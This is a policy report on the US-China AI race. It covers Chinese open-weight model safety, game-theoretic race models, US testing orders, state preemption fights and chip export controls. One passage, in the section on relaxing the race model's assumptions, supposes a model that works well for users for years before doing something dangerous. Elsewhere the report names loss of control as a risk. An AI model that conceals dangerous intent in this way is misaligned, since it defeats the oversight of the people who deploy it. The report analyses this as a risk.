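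The balance between the benefits and risks of open models depends on the type of danger. In cybersecurity, defenders can use a model to find and repair a flaw before an attack, though many organisations are slow to do so. There is no comparable repair for a population exposed to a new pathogen, so the argument that openness helps defenders is much weaker for biology. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) rejects a general choice between open and closed models and proposes releasing weights only when there is credible evidence that people can manage the risks. That evidence has to come before the release because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

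Several Chinese companies moved in this direction in the second half of 2026. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. This cut the new model's score on the company's own hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, which was still higher than K3's score.

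The government was reconsidering too. In July the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and one option was to bar public release, according to CNAS (2026). In October the ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Exports of "world-leading" language models might also be restricted. Concordia AI does not expect the proposal to end open release, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests Beijing may introduce different rules for different levels of risk.

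These measures have strategic as well as safety purposes. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset. A government might write the same export rule to keep a weapon to itself or to keep it from criminals.

### Why safety practice is weaker in China

There are four common explanations for the weaker safety practice at Chinese companies: they have fewer resources, their models are less capable, their researchers have a different culture, or the state prefers capability to safety. Only the last supports the claim that China's plans put safety second. The cause affects what other countries can do about the problem. Shared testing methods could help a company that lacks experience, but they would do little to change the policy of a government that has chosen capability over safety.

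Limited resources explain some of the difference. Lawfare reports that nearly every AI researcher its writers met in China complained about a shortage of computing power, and safety tests use chips that could be training the next model. But writing a policy or publishing results takes few resources, and Z.AI and DeepSeek have recently raised billions of dollars. More money doesn't guarantee better safety practices either, since xAI is far richer than Z.AI but scored lower.

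Chinese companies' lag in capability is a stronger explanation for their relaxed attitude. Chinese engineers told Mint that an existential threat seemed distant because they were still months or more behind the Americans. If that is the reason, companies should become more careful as their models improve, and several have done so since August 2026. The cause is harder to identify because Moonshot announced its restrictions only a week after the ministry published its proposed export ban. But if companies were responding to the ministry, the state was pushing them towards caution.

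Culture probably matters too. Qian told Mint that Chinese researchers do not have the same habit of assessing how their work affects society. The habit seems to be growing, at least outside the companies. Chinese institutions published an average of 26 papers a month on frontier AI safety in the year to mid-2025, up from 11 a year earlier, according to ZDNet Korea. In September 2026, Zeng Yi argued in a newspaper for Party officials that nobody should deploy superintelligent AI until scientists have confirmed that people can control it.

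The argument that the state prefers capabilities to safety rests mainly on its binding rules. Regulators can make companies test thousands of chatbot answers, but they have not made them test for help with biological weapons. Singer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* reports that experts on the national standards committee have discussed both that danger and the misuse of open models by terrorists, so the omission looks deliberate. One state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China. DT Next's opinion article *Risk and reward* compares Beijing's attitude to AI with the way governments once treated nuclear energy, as a useful technology to share with friends.

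This evidence suggests that the state considers catastrophic risk remote and has given more weight to the benefits of spreading AI. It supports part of the concern, because in practice safety has come second when it conflicts with spreading AI, but it does not show that officials would accept a danger they believed to be close. The US federal government has not made tests for catastrophic risks a general condition of release either.

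Two events would reveal more about China's priorities. One is a major accident or attack involving a Chinese open model. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks this could turn Beijing against open release, though she expects officials would end it without disclosing what happened. The other is a DeepSeek model reaching L3 for the first time. If DeepSeek withheld the model's weights, the company would lose users and the state would lose some influence abroad, so the decision would show how much both are willing to give up for safety.

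## How competition can lower safety: a formal model

The last premise of the concern is that China's rivals must hurry, which weakens their own safety work. This assumes that developers who fear losing a race will take fewer precautions, even if an accident would hurt them too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this claim with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The teams in the model could be companies or countries, and nothing in it is specific to China.

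### The model

Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, which reflects how many precautions it takes. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is c − s. The fastest team wins, and only the winner's AI goes into use. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
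|---|---|---|
| n | Number of teams | 2 or more |
| c | Capability: how good a team is at building AI | 0 to µ, all values equally likely |
| µ | Highest possible capability; when µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners | Above 0 |
| s | Safety level, and the chance that the winner's AI works | 0 to 1 |
| e | Enmity: how much a team dislikes a rival's safe victory | 0 to 1 |
| Δ | The leader's capability minus the follower's | 0 to µ |

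A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. When e is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can raise its payoff by changing only its own choice.

### Two teams that know each other's capability

Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. Because the follower starts Δ behind, it can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be almost s − Δ, the probability that its AI works. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e).

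Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can take precautions up to Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake. If Δ/e is more than 1, the leader takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula.

For a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Follower's payoff from overtaking | Follower's payoff from giving way | Chance of disaster |
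|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 20% |

Halving the enmity cuts the risk by two-thirds, although the technology and the lead stay the same.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also gives the follower's safety level as (1 − e)Δ/e. With enmity (e) of 0.5, this level is 0.2, which makes the two teams equally fast, so the leader would lose if it took any more precautions.

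This leaves the leader with an expected 0.4 and the follower with 0.2. Both would do better if the leader took full precautions and the follower let it win, since they would then get 1 and 0.5. But the follower could get almost 0.8 by overtaking at that point, so it would need a strong reason to keep such a bargain.

Dario Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China matches the model when enmity is 1, because the leader's safety then equals its lead. With less enmity, the leader can be more cautious than that, since the follower would prefer a safe defeat to a dangerous attempt at winning. Nobody knows how to convert a lead of six or seven months into a value of Δ, so the model can show what raises or lowers the risk but not how large it is.

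### How published plans affect the race

A published plan can change what a rival believes about the size of the lead. Suppose an American leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5, but the leader mistakes Chinese targets for achievements and thinks the lead is only 0.1. It then sets its safety at 0.2 instead of the 0.4 that its true lead allows, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 per cent.

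Underestimating the rival also hurts the leader. A leader that thinks it is 0.3 ahead sets its safety at 0.6. A follower that sees this overtakes it by setting its own safety just under 0.4, so the leader loses the race but the chance of disaster stays at about 60 per cent. The leader's expected payoff is about 0.2 after either mistake, but exaggerating the rival's strength is worse for anyone who cares only about avoiding disaster.

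Plans can also change beliefs about enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the follower's affects the calculation above. While the United States leads, the relevant enmity is Beijing's dislike of an American victory, which determines whether Chinese developers would gamble to prevent one. Chen Yixin's description of foreign technological monopoly as a security danger suggests that this dislike is strong. American dislike of a Chinese victory matters more if China takes the lead or if luck can decide the race.

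Finally, one country's plan can persuade another that it has a rival. A team with no competitor has no reason to give up any safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. If Beijing mainly wants to spread existing AI, Americans who see its plans as a sprint towards AGI are racing against a partly imagined rival, though DeepSeek and Z.AI openly say they are aiming at AGI.

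### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races in which teams know different amounts about capability. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about its own capability cannot tell whether skimping on safety would help it win, so it has little reason to do it. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the biggest risks, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever the follower is close, however strong they both are, which is why public knowledge is the most dangerous condition in the first column. In the second column, public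 knowledge is safer than private knowledge because a leader that knows it is well ahead can be careful and still win.

Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the fastest team always wins and add a parameter, "decisiveness" (m), that sets how much a lead in speed improves a team's odds. A team with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 77 per cent if m is 6. In their main example, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Openness is therefore more likely to help early in a technology's development, when luck matters more, and more likely to do harm near the end.

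Emery-Xu and colleagues use historical cases to show that boasting can be worse than either secrecy or openness. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force already believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. A publicly announced Chinese plan to lead the world by 2030, with no way to check progress, carries a similar danger, although public tests of Chinese models now give outsiders much better evidence than the Air Force had.

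Openness has a further advantage in a race that lasts for years, because each side can respond to what the other does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest models. The longer a model stays hidden, the larger the lead a cheating company can build before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues' finding is therefore a poor argument for secrecy if the rivals have any hope of cooperating.

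### Safety research and the temptation to go faster

Making safety easier to achieve does not always make an AI race safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors in which developers choose between safety and performance. If a breakthrough makes a given level of performance safer, developers may use it to build a system that is more powerful and just as risky. Economists call this risk compensation. Drivers with seat belts may drive faster for the same reason, but competition between developers makes the effect stronger and can cancel the whole safety benefit.

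The exception is a developer so careless that it already gets nearly all the performance it can. Because it has little performance left to gain, new safety methods reduce the risk. Safety research may therefore help most with the least careful developers, which is a reason to share it with careless rivals.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which three companies race and each uses 5 per cent of its computing power for safety. When Gan raises this to 25 per cent, the companies also raise the share they use to make AI more capable, from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75 to 54 per cent, but by less than it would if the companies kept to their old speed.

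A larger lead does not always reduce the danger either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe find that a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile holds back from risky technology unless it catches up. But they also find that a capable and very hostile follower will cut corners to gain an advantage, and that the shared risk then falls if it catches up. By this reasoning, a strong and hostile China kept slightly behind could be more dangerous than one that had drawn level.

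An experiment with 338 people gives some support to the idea that falling behind encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of players repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. The unsafe move paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback. Players chose it more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference. The effect of falling behind appeared only in exploratory analysis, after the planned hypotheses had failed, and people playing for small stakes may be a poor guide to how governments behave.

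### Relaxing the assumptions

**Safety may help performance.** A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that an AI may need some safety to work at all. Suppose the first 0.5 of safety does not reduce speed. A follower then gains nothing by going below 0.5, and a leader that is 0.2 ahead can always choose 0.7 without falling behind. In the example with enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 30 per cent. The assumption probably fits ordinary reliability well, because customers avoid products that fail. It is less reassuring about loss of control, since a model could work well for its users for years before it did anything dangerous.

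The race may continue after one country wins. If a country can come second and still build its own system a few months later, it has less reason to gamble on coming first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that companies may even delay to learn from a rival's experiments. But the loser can then cause a disaster too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states take fewer precautions when the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, because each has less control over the total risk. If enmity is at its maximum, neither state knows its own capability, and both states' safety matters equally, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's mattered (unless the risk was already low enough for full precautions).

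**A disaster may not hurt everyone equally.** If the follower's payoff from a disaster is d instead of 0, the leader's safety becomes (1 − d)Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, a follower that expects to survive fairly well (d = 0.25) reduces the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.3. A follower that fears disaster far more than defeat (d = −1) lets the leader raise it to 0.8. Americans therefore have a practical reason to want Chinese leaders to heed extinction warnings like the one *Qiushi* printed in November 2026.

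Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may worry less about disasters than democracies do, and that a democracy would lower its own safety in response. Their evidence is that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war, which is weak support for a claim about AI.

Companies inside one country race each other regardless of what foreign rivals do, so a state is not a single player. In Gan's example, three domestic companies finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that serves their joint interest would extend the work to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 per cent. The 75 per cent is an assumption taken from a published scenario, but the comparison shows that a country could face a dangerous race with no foreign rival.

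Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that companies shift resources from safety to speed as more competitors join the race. With enough competitors, companies keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. A company that credibly commits to caution can persuade others to slow down, but Gan finds that this achieves much less than a rule for all companies.

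Outsiders may also blame a state for what its companies do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) quotes research showing that Chinese military researchers connected the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, with those of the United States as a whole. American readers can make the same mistake when they treat a Chinese start-up's ambitions as the Party's. A rival has little reason to rely on a government's promise of restraint unless that government can make its companies keep it.

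### When the race becomes an assurance game

People who think a race is unavoidable often compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In an assurance game, each side would rather pause if the other pauses but race if the other races. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

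In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a "trust dilemma". They reason that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing towards it also raises the risk of war and of losing control, so states that want to survive should prefer to cooperate.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when this is true. Two countries each choose to pause or to race, and a country that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The cost of a disaster, C, is measured against the value of a safe victory, so C = 2 means that a disaster is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

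| Cost of disaster (C) | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Race | Race | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Pause | Race | Both pause or both race |
| Above about 8.9 | Pause | Pause | Both pause |

The middle row is the assurance game. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, its boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so a pause becomes possible at a lower cost of disaster. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Their mathematics does not depend on that view, but their claim that governments increasingly fear loss of control rests mostly on Western polls, open letters and summits, which provide little evidence about Beijing.

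*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that both sides race however terrible a disaster would be, because the disaster would harm them equally and that harm cancels out when each compares its options. But the harm cancels out only if the chance of disaster is the same whichever option a country chooses. When a country's own caution changes that chance, as in the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Roussel and colleagues, the size of the disaster affects the decision.

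Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern when two companies can change speed at any time. In one of their examples, safety research advances at half of AI's maximum speed. All-out racing is then an equilibrium when their measure of disaster risk is below 1. "Pacing", in which AI advances no faster than safety research, is an equilibrium when the measure is above 0.5, so either can last between 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds and so favours restraint, which partly addresses the concern about risk compensation.

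Published plans matter most in an assurance game, where a plan that convinces Americans that China will race can cause a race neither country wanted, and a believable promise to hold back can prevent one. In a prisoner's dilemma, such a promise would not change America's best choice, because America would do better by racing whatever China did. Words alone may not be believable, however. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that even when both countries gain from restraint, it lasts only while each can detect a secret advance by the other in time to respond.

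## How fear of China has shaped American decisions, and how Beijing has answered

Race models show how fear of a rival could make a country less careful. The evidence since 2024 that fear of China has done this in the United States is mixed. When officials or companies cited China as a reason to hurry, the federal government dropped one safety measure and weakened another, but Congress has not overridden state AI laws, and officials have kept some safety work partly because of the rivalry.

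### The proposal for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the top of its recommendations. Its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) asks Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. AI, cloud and data-centre companies would get multiyear government contracts, and the project would get a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, which makes suppliers fill its orders before others. The recommendation includes no safety tests and no plan for keeping an AGI under control.

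The commission offered little evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but the commission's report of almost 800 pages mentions AGI only in recommending an American programme. The commission also judged that the United States was ahead in most of what AI depends on. Beijing was exploring AGI without committing much to it, as described in the section on AGI.

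The commission cannot pass laws or spend money, so its proposal removed no existing protection. A few months later, Axios (2025) interviewed two commission members and described wide support in both parties for outcompeting China, at a time when neither Congress nor the new administration planned much regulation.

### What the AI Action Plan dropped and kept

President Trump repealed the main federal AI safety rule, his predecessor's 2023 order, on his first day in office in January 2025. The order had required companies to share safety test results with the government before releasing models above a certain capability, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026).

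The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) defends the repeal by arguing that American companies need freedom from red tape to keep their lead. It opens with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction compares AI to the space race but doesn't mention China. Later sections call for the government to counter Chinese influence on international standards and to test Chinese models for censorship. Rivalry was therefore only part of the case for deregulation. Vice President Vance also argued that heavy regulation would unfairly favor established companies.

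The White House kept more safety work than its language about dominance suggests. It recommended that the government test whether frontier models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also wanted research into how models work and how to control them because, as CSET notes, unpredictable systems are hard to use in national security. Institutions with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the government would enforce this rather than rely on assurances.

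In one passage, the White House even used the race as an argument for testing. It reasoned that because America leads, the dangers in American models probably show what its adversaries will soon have.

### The testing order that Trump postponed

The administration became more interested in testing in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, its system for finding security flaws. The table shows how the federal approach changed.

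| Measure | What it asked of companies | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Share safety test results before releasing the most capable models (compulsory) | Trump repealed it in January 2025 |
| Draft order, May 2026 | Give the government up to 90 days to study a model before release (voluntary) | Trump postponed it on 21 May |
| Signed order, June 2026 | Give the government up to 30 days (voluntary) | Officials have no power to block a release |

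CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reports that the draft executive order would have had the National Security Agency run classified tests and given security specialists in finance and healthcare early access to models. Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

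This is the clearest case of fear of China delaying a safety measure, because the president himself gave that reason. But AI companies had their own reasons to want a weaker order. Gold and Holmes (2026), in *White House postpones executive order on AI*, report that some preferred a review of about 14 days to one of 90. A company that wants to start selling a new model would prefer the shorter review even without Chinese competition.

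The delay lasted less than two weeks. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, describes the signed order as a sharp change from the administration's earlier position, and the order did give federal officials a larger role than they had in 2025. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that the government can neither approve nor stop a model's launch.

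In September several heads of American AI companies called for slower development or more oversight. Trump replied that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a post that Zee News' *Trump vs. Silicon Valley* quotes. He also claimed that the United States was ahead of every other country "by a lot". If that is true, the basic race model supports more caution, because a leader that is far ahead can take more precautions without losing.

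The Trump administration was willing to restrict American companies despite fear of China. ABC News reports that the administration temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and Trump boasted of stopping the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

### The fight over state laws

Critics of state AI laws argue that a patchwork of rules would slow American companies. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the patchwork could disrupt innovation at a time when innovation was "very critical to the global competitiveness" of American AI (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026)). The White House has accepted this argument, but Congress has not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a broad proposal to override state laws.

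In December 2025 Trump tried another approach, ordering the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws the department considered too burdensome. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, and the effort stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

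Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise in June 2026. For three years, states would lose the power to regulate how companies build AI, though they could still regulate its use. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports.

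Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged in September that major safety legislation was unlikely before a serious incident. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which may have improved the chances of such legislation. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The new version would also require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The competitiveness argument has kept the state laws under threat but has not yet led to their removal.

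### What companies asked for

In a March 2025 submission to the White House, quoted by ChinaTalk, OpenAI wrote that China was "determined to overtake us by 2030". 2030 is also the final deadline in the 2017 Plan. OpenAI cited the rivalry in asking for relief from state AI laws and freedom to train on copyrighted material. Anthropic also cited China in its own submission that month, but it asked for tighter controls on chip exports and government testing of powerful models.

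The two companies drew different conclusions from the same rival, and each asked for policies that suited its business or existing views. So when a company cites China to support a policy, it is worth asking whether the company would want that policy anyway.

### Rivalry among American companies

American developers mostly compete with one another. In the December 2026 ranking described earlier, the best Chinese model was twelfth. Cheap Chinese models win customers, but a company with one of the best models has more reason to watch the other leading American companies. In the models of an AI race, a company's precautions depend on the gap to its nearest rival, and for these companies that rival is usually American.

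Sam Altman of OpenAI acknowledged the pressure to compete in September when he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He asked the government to help with international coordination. His statement is consistent with the companies having weakened their safety promises.

Domestic competition probably explains more of American companies' conduct than fear of China does, while fear of China probably explains more of the government's. The two also reinforce each other. A common federal rule would stop American companies from gaining an advantage by cutting precautions, but officials cite China as one of their main reasons for not adopting one.

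### Does talk of a race change opinions?

In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested how Americans respond to talk of an AI arms race with China by giving randomly chosen groups different messages about it. A national security official's message urging the United States to stay ahead did little to change people's views, but a warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war reduced support for spending more on military AI.

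The survey was conducted in 2018, long before ChatGPT, and covered military spending and cooperation with China, not safety rules for companies. It still suggests that an appeal to national rivalry does not automatically persuade the public. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The poll does not show how many of them wanted stricter rules, and officials may respond to talk of a race differently from voters.

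### The critics' case

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University distinguished three dangers in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes cooperation look naive. An actual race encourages developers to neglect safety, and the winner could gain far too much power. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese sprint to superintelligence, and that Americans could cause one by acting as if it were already happening.

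In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that the race would be dangerous even if China were taking part, because of the risks of war and loss of control described in the previous section. They add that even if America won and kept control of the system, the American government would hold power that neither Congress nor the courts could check, which would undermine the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

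These arguments depend on how likely each side thinks the other is to be persuaded to hold back. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument also depends on evidence about China's present aims, which could change.

### The defenders' case

Dario Amodei of Anthropic shares much of the critics' fear of AI but wants the United States to stay ahead of China. In a September 2026 essay calling for slower development, he wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" for the world, and he wanted Washington to keep its limits on chip exports (Mint). He thinks slowing China makes it safer for the United States to slow down too.

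Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country needs a comfortable lead, rather than one of only weeks, to have time for safety work at the most dangerous moment. He also warned that American laboratories were so poorly protected that China could steal the results of their work.

Other defenders focus on China's government. An essay from the Hudson Institute, a conservative Washington think tank, treats the 2017 Plan, the surveillance in Xinjiang and the PLA's ambitions as parts of one project to remake the world. It describes Chinese AI as "centralized and regimented", but local projects duplicate one another, private companies have their own aims and the PLA has trouble with procurement. It also claims that the PLA automatically owns any AI that a private Chinese company develops. Chinese law can oblige companies to help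 the state, but the PLA still has to advertise for AI products and pay for them.

The Hudson essay is stronger on international standards. Documents leaked in 2019 showed China shaping a UN agency's facial recognition standards in ways that favoured surveillance. Such influence could make it harder for international bodies to restrain Beijing.

A country can also compete hard without weakening its safety rules. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* urges the United States to compete and warns that Americans underestimate China, but it says the main American obstacles are in power lines, building permits and data centres. Washington regulates this infrastructure heavily and AI models lightly, while Beijing does roughly the reverse. On this account, building faster would help the United States compete more than cutting safety tests would.

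Aschenbrenner and Amodei are right that a lead can give a country time to work on safety, but the country has to use the time that way. In May 2026 Trump cited the American lead as a reason not to sign even a voluntary testing order. As long as officials treat giving up any of the lead as a loss, a longer lead will not make anyone safer.

### The fear of a German bomb

The Manhattan Project shows what can happen when a country builds something dangerous for fear that an enemy will get it first. The fear was reasonable at first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and in 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over.

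By 1942 the German army had concluded that an atomic bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and had handed the research to civilians. The Americans did not know this, and they greatly expanded their own project that year. In late 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat soon left the American project because its original purpose was gone, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and used two against Japan in August.

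The scientists were still cautious enough to calculate before the test whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and they concluded that it could not. But the authorities did not evacuate nearby residents, some of whom were exposed to radioactive fallout.

The comparison with AI partly supports the critics, because a large programme acquires money, staff and new purposes, and so may continue after the threat that justified it has disappeared. It also supports the defenders, because nobody in 1939 could have known that Germany would fail, and a German bomb would have been a catastrophe. Outsiders know far more about Chinese AI than the Allies knew about German physics, since anyone can download and test many of the best Chinese models, but they would find a secret state laboratory much harder to detect.

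### American chip controls and Chinese self-reliance

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The controls are one reason American laboratories lead. They also gave Beijing a new reason to build an industry that Washington cannot cut off.

In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo points out that China's previous five-year plan predates American export controls on chips, which helps explain why the new plan is more concerned with security. Kendra Schaefer attributes the new plan's drive for efficient computing to the controls as well. Chinese organisations use cloud computing less than American ones, with a utilisation rate of about 28 per cent against roughly 60 per cent. State-owned companies and government agencies have tended to run their own computers, and the planners want to move more organisations onto large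 public clouds, which use scarce chips more efficiently. Local governments also encourage the use of Chinese chips. Beijing's city government refunds 40 per cent of the cost of computing on Chinese-made hardware but only 30 per cent on foreign hardware, according to American Affairs.

China's policy of self-reliance predates the American export controls. China launched its first big national chip fund in 2014 and announced its Made in China 2025 programme the following year. American pressure made self-reliance more urgent and gave Chinese chip makers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

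Whether US chip export controls help America depends on how soon the most dangerous AI systems arrive. If they are only a few years away, the benefit of slowing China now may outweigh the boost the controls give its chip industry later. If they are decades away, China may be making its own advanced chips by then, and Washington will have lost its influence over the supply.

American policy has also been inconsistent. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by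 that date, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments.

The approvals are hard to reconcile with the claim that a voluntary 90-day test would endanger the American lead. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and Beijing evidently feared that dependence when it limited imports. Washington tightened its policy again in November 2026 with a rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Members of both parties want Congress to permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips.

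### How Beijing describes American ambitions

Foreign technology spurred China's AI plans from the beginning. The Hudson Institute recounts that in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion of the board game Go in front of more than 280 million Chinese viewers. AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, and the State Council issued the 2017 Plan less than two months later. A plan of that size probably took longer than two months to draft, so the second match cannot have been its only cause.

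Chinese domestic plans do not always mention the rivalry. AI Plus came out a month after the American Action Plan, but according to American Affairs it mentions neither competition nor the United States. In 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition", according to ChinaTalk. Other Chinese texts are blunter. That year Gao Wen, a scientist who had briefed Xi on AI, called the technology a "strategic commanding height in great power competition".

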